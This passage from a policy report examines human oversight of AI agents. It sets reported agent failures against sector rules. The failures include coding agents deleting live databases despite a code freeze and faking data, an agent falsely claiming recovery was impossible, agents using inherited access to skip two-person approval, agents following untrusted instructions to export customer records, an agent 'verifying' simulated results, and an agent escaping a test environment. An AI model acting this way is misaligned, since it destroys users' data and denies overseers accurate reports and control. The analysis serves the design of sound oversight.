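Recent experiments support much of Green's first argument, though people catch a substantial share of errors in some settings. His second argument is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without an oversight rule. A more hopeful article in The Parliament Magazine notes that British child welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice, and argues that the EU AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In practice this is close to Green's position, since both would make an organisation prove that its reviewers can do the job.

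### Ways to improve review

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because they get poor information, and that better interfaces would help. Instead of showing only the code, a permission request could say that a command will delete 4,000 files and whether they can be restored. This would address the unclear requests in the file-damage reports. But the dermatology study suggests that extra information can also make a wrong answer look right, so developers need to test new interfaces on both wrong and correct outputs.

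Another reply is to let software do the routine checking and save people for the difficult cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. This suggests that adding a tired person to a good filter achieves very little when the dangers are obvious. People may add more where the filter lacks information, such as whether a customer agreed to a new price. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

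A bank could test its reviewers by adding deliberately wrong payments to their queue, but seeded errors like these are a useful test only if there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to 50% to 69%.

Seeded errors may not keep reviewers alert for long. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a known failure can fade quickly. An organisation would probably have to seed errors often, and reviewers would then see more errors than in normal work.

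Organisations can also audit the reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. The Joint Research Centre's fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes that the person and the AI produce together. This would catch problems that testing the AI alone would miss, such as lenders overriding a fair system to favour applicants of their own nationality.

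### When review works

Review works best when the reviewer can check the output against something the AI didn't produce, as with dual authorisation of payments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists were trained to read the samples themselves, so they could check the AI's answers against them.

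Expertise in the task helps reviewers catch errors more than familiarity with AI does. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no significant difference. A bank should therefore choose payment reviewers who know its suppliers, even if they have never used an AI agent.

Feedback probably helps too. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that improvement. A payments clerk who never finds out which approved payments were wrong gets practice but not this feedback.

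The reviewer also needs enough time, a chance to act before the harm is done, and the authority to say no. The FSB and the ICO already ask for that authority.

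## How deployed agents have failed, and which rules would have caught it

Human reviewers miss many errors, so a rule's usefulness depends partly on the kinds of error agents make. The failures of 2025 and 2026 fall into seven kinds: destructive actions, false reports, actions beyond the agent's authority, misread goals, following instructions from untrusted sources, small errors that add up, and failures between agents. Many of the best-documented incidents come from software development, which the sector rules don't directly cover.

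### Deleted data and false reports

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using a coding agent from Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. It deleted the live database anyway, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

The agent also produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page. SFist (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin recovery was impossible, which was wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions describe a rollback that also reverses database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. If Lemkin had given up on the data, the false report would have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

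The code freeze was only an instruction to the model, not a preset limit.

Another company, PocketOS, lost its database even faster. A coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among the 695 incidents it analyses from two public databases.

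Stop switches can fail too. An agent built on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, started deleting a Meta employee's email. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Agents also make false reports when they haven't deleted anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 25 of them, the original error was a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up or a check it had never done. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

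### Actions beyond the agent's authority

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon normally requires two people to approve such changes. But Kiro could bypass this requirement because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access, according to Wang and colleagues.

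Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI", in a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The two explanations can both be right, since someone gave the agent too much access and the agent used it in a way a careful engineer probably wouldn't have. The Decoder mentions a second outage, after engineers let another Amazon agent resolve a problem on its own.

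In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Express Tribune.

### Misread goals and untrusted instructions

A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs near him. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. The damage was trivial, but an insurer's treasury agent could make the same mistake if it were asked to find the best deposit rate and moved £3 million to the bank offering that rate.

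Other agents follow instructions from people they shouldn't trust. At a financial services firm, someone got an account-reconciliation agent to export 45,000 customer records. Wang and colleagues note that the agent needed no approval for the export, and that the firm's systems logged it only after the data had left.

Security tests often focus on attacks like this one and leave out misread goals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports on AI agents and related systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known security test, involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still misread a user's goal, as in the egg purchase.

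### Small errors over long tasks

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. The model was asked to make each edit and then reverse it. For example, it split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back into one. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference is an error.

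After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, as measured by similarity to the original. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20, so a reviewer who checked only the first round trip would have seen little wrong.

Most of the 19 models handled Python code without loss but did much worse on other documents, such as earnings statements. Four of the models did slightly worse when given basic tools for editing files. The study tested models from spring 2026 and earlier, so newer ones may do better. Nobody corrected the models' mistakes along the way.

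An agent's errors can also add up. An Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers kept talking it into lowering prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke, although no single discount would have ruined it.

### Reliability and capability

An agent can be capable without being reliable. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 payment tasks on average. One always fails the same ten, so a company can avoid assigning it those ten. The other has a 90% chance of success at every task, so the company can't predict which payments it will get wrong.

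In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The two agents have the same accuracy, but the predictable one scores 1, because its *p* is always 1 or 0, while the unpredictable one scores 0.64.

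The researchers also measured how well agents coped with reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether their stated confidence matched their results. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, and consistency stayed low, but recent models broke fewer rules. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

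The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one with 26 usable tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust a standard that accepts a single successful run as proof. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who approves each output can catch some of the failures.

### Teams of agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues' *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

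The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no software could meet both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points worse on safety than a single agent. A company can therefore learn little about how a team will behave by testing one agent.

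Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis task. Each coder kept to its own part, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the models, the gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to enforce them.

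No patients were involved, and the study tested only Anthropic's models. It also relied on one of those models to identify the behaviours.

### Who reports failures, and who doesn't

Public records show how agents fail but not how often. The two databases that Wang and colleagues used draw largely on media reports, so they probably over-represent severe failures, consumer products and English-language news. Failures that companies catch internally rarely appear in them.

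Kumar and colleagues' registry is biased toward vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, which make up 285 of its 487 records. Only five of those 285 involved real harm. Harm occurred in 54% of the registry's records on fully autonomous generative AI agents and 8% of those on assistants. This difference doesn't prove that autonomy causes harm, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability reports or demonstrations.

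Some of the people who compile these records have a commercial interest in them. Employees of a company that sells agent security products compiled the registry. Cyera, whose *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, also sells such products.

Regulated sectors are mostly missing from the recorded failures. Of the highly autonomous agents Wang and colleagues use as examples, one worked for a financial services firm and another managed a cryptocurrency wallet, but none worked for a hospital, a benefits office, or a power or water company. These organisations may use fewer agents, control them better or keep their failures private, and the databases can't show which explanation is right.

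Surveys of AI use don't show how often agents fail. The FSB's draft guidance reports that large international banks, big trading firms and payment providers are relatively advanced users of AI, and that insurers increasingly use it to handle claims. But these findings cover AI of all kinds and include no failure rate for agents. A useful survey would ask firms how many actions their agents took, how many went wrong, and who or what caught each error.

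The two databases that Wang and colleagues used also leave out what a regulator would most want to know: how autonomous the agent was, whether an approval step existed, and whether anyone could undo the damage. In the registry, 390 of the 487 records lack information on whether safeguards worked. Records can also misstate the damage. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, wrongly describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent.

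### The failures against the rules

The tables below assume that each kind of failure happened at an organisation that was covered by the rule and followed it properly. Nobody has tested the rules against these incidents, so the entries are judgements. The approval triggers in the first table come from the FSB's guidance.

| Failure | Trading rules (binding) | Approval triggers in finance (voluntary) | 2026 guidance on AI agents (voluntary) | Independent protection under IEC 61508 (standard) |
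|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | Miss it: they limit orders, not deletions | Prevent it if deletion is a listed action | Prevents it: deleting critical records needs approval | Prevents a physical accident, misses lost data |
| Beyond authority | Prevent oversized orders: limits are outside the agent's control | Prevent it if the agent has only the permissions it needs | Prevents it: the agent has its own identity and few permissions | Prevents it if the agent can't change the settings |
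| Misread goal | Miss it if the order is within limits | Miss a small purchase | Misses it if the action seems low-impact | Prevents an accident whatever the goal |
| Untrusted instructions | Miss a data leak | Prevent a leak if exports need approval | Prevents a leak: sending data out needs approval | Prevents an accident, misses a leak |
| Small errors adding up | Prevent large losses: running totals hit a limit | Miss it: no single step needs approval | Misses it unless someone checks the cumulative result | Prevents an accident when a reading passes the limit |
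| False report | Detect it: monitoring uses order records | Detect it if approvers use independent records | May detect it through live monitoring | Prevents an accident: it has its own sensor |
| Several agents | Prevent large losses: firm-wide limits count every order | May detect it in tests of agents together | Misses it if agents wrongly approve each other's work | Prevents an accident whichever agent erred |

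The next table covers rules that mainly govern decisions about people. Its first column combines phase 1 of Utah's trial with the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check, because both rely on a clinician's review.

| Failure | Clinician's review (binding) | Insurance denial laws (binding) | Canada's directive, level III (binding) | EU AI Act, high-risk duties (binding from December 2027) |
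|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | Prevents a bad prescription, misses a deleted record | Miss it: they cover only denials | Misses a deleted record that isn't part of a decision | Miss it in coding or payments, which aren't listed |
| Beyond authority | Detects a drug outside the permitted list | Prevent software from denying care | Prevents a final decision without an official | Prevent it in listed uses with built-in constraints |
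| Misread goal | Detects it if the clinician knows what the patient needs | Miss a wrong approval | May detect it in the outside review | Miss it in shopping, which isn't listed |
| Untrusted instructions | Detects it if the result looks wrong | Miss a data leak | Misses a data leak | Miss it in reconciling accounts, which isn't listed |
| Small errors adding up | Misses it: each review covers one case | Detect it only if it ends in a denial | May detect it in quality checks | May detect it in listed uses through ongoing risk management |
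| False report | Misses facts the AI left out | Detect it if the clinician reads the file | Misses it if the official reads only a summary | Detect it if staff check other records |
| Several agents | Detects a wrong recommendation | Detect a wrong denial: a clinician must decide | Misses a form that an agent never passes on | May detect it in listed uses: linked agents count as one system |

Independent protection works well because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, but it works only for dangers that engineers can define in advance. The EU AI Act doesn't cover several of these failures because the agents' purposes aren't on its list of high-risk uses.

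### Deletion and the 2026 guidance

The 2026 guidance on AI agents fits the deletions most closely. It would have required prior approval at PocketOS, and a token limited to managing domains wouldn't have worked on the database. Limiting the token is a stronger protection than requiring approval, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

Approval also has to come from a system the agent can't override. Lemkin had already told Replit's agent not to make changes, so another instruction to ask first might not have helped.

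Companies can limit the damage by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. PocketOS's agent could delete the backups along with the database. The guidance supports separate backups because it puts reversibility ahead of efficiency, but a small software company may never read the guidance.

### Two-person approval and inherited access

At the time of the Kiro outage, Amazon required two-person approval, but the requirement didn't apply to an agent with the engineer's access. Any rule that relies on two-person approval, such as the FSB's suggestion for large payments, could fail in the same way.

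Wang and colleagues identify four ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip the step, the step can be missing for the one action that matters, the agent can inherit the authority of the person it should ask, or people can approve without checking, which is the only failure that more careful reviewers would fix.

A bank's payment agent needs its own identity, and the bank's software should reject any approval from that identity, even if the agent is working for a senior employee. The bank can test this before launch by having someone with approval rights give the agent a payment task, then checking that the payment still waits for two people to approve it.

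### Agents that approve other agents

The 2026 guidance suggests that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes. Srinivasan and colleagues found evidence against relying on this. In their experiments, agents reviewed one another's work, sometimes with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, but the teams didn't reliably match a single agent.

California's insurance law is more promising because it makes one clinician answerable for each denial. That clinician's role is similar to the safety lead's in the experiments, although that lead was an AI agent. A rule for teams of agents could make a named person responsible for the whole result and give them the authority to stop any part of the work. That person would also need to test the agents together, since nine agents that each do their job correctly can still produce unsafe software.

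### Failures that begin in low-risk steps

Under many rules, the oversight a use needs depends on how much harm it could do. Critics can object that such rules miss failures that begin with harmless-looking steps. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that on 4 November 2026 Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. The task was to renumber pages, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, and almost any severity scale would rate that as low-risk. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files from a Dropbox version history that Claude couldn't reach.

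*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides broader evidence for the objection. In the failed runs from the larger of its two collections, the error typically first appeared 18% of the way through. Across all 95 failed runs in both collections, the error usually began as a wrong plan or belief. The agents had evidence against it before the run failed in 68 runs, but acted on that evidence in only seven. A rule triggered only by dangerous actions would have missed most of these early mistakes.

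A rule can judge the severity of each action instead of the whole task. Renumbering pages is harmless, but deleting a year of notes is serious whatever the agent was asked to do. If the software had paused before the deletion, Claude could have done the renumbering without supervision and Baude would have kept his files. This also takes much less work than having someone review every early step.

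The reply largely answers the objection for deletions, payments and data exports. The objection is stronger against rules that classify a whole system before launch, such as Canada's questionnaire and the EU's list, because a system with a low-risk purpose may still be able to take a high-risk action.

But judging each action separately doesn't help when no single action is severe. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, many edits that each looked routine added up to a damaged document. A company could catch this by regularly comparing the document with a saved original, much as trading firms check the running total of their orders.

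Judging actions also fails when an early mistake makes a harmful action look correct. If an agent misreads a kidney test and recommends renewing a drug, a physician who sees only its summary may approve it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI annotator judged that human review could have caught 33% of the failures, and an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74%. These percentages are rough because nobody reran the tasks with those controls, but they suggest that the physician should see the original test result before approving the renewal.
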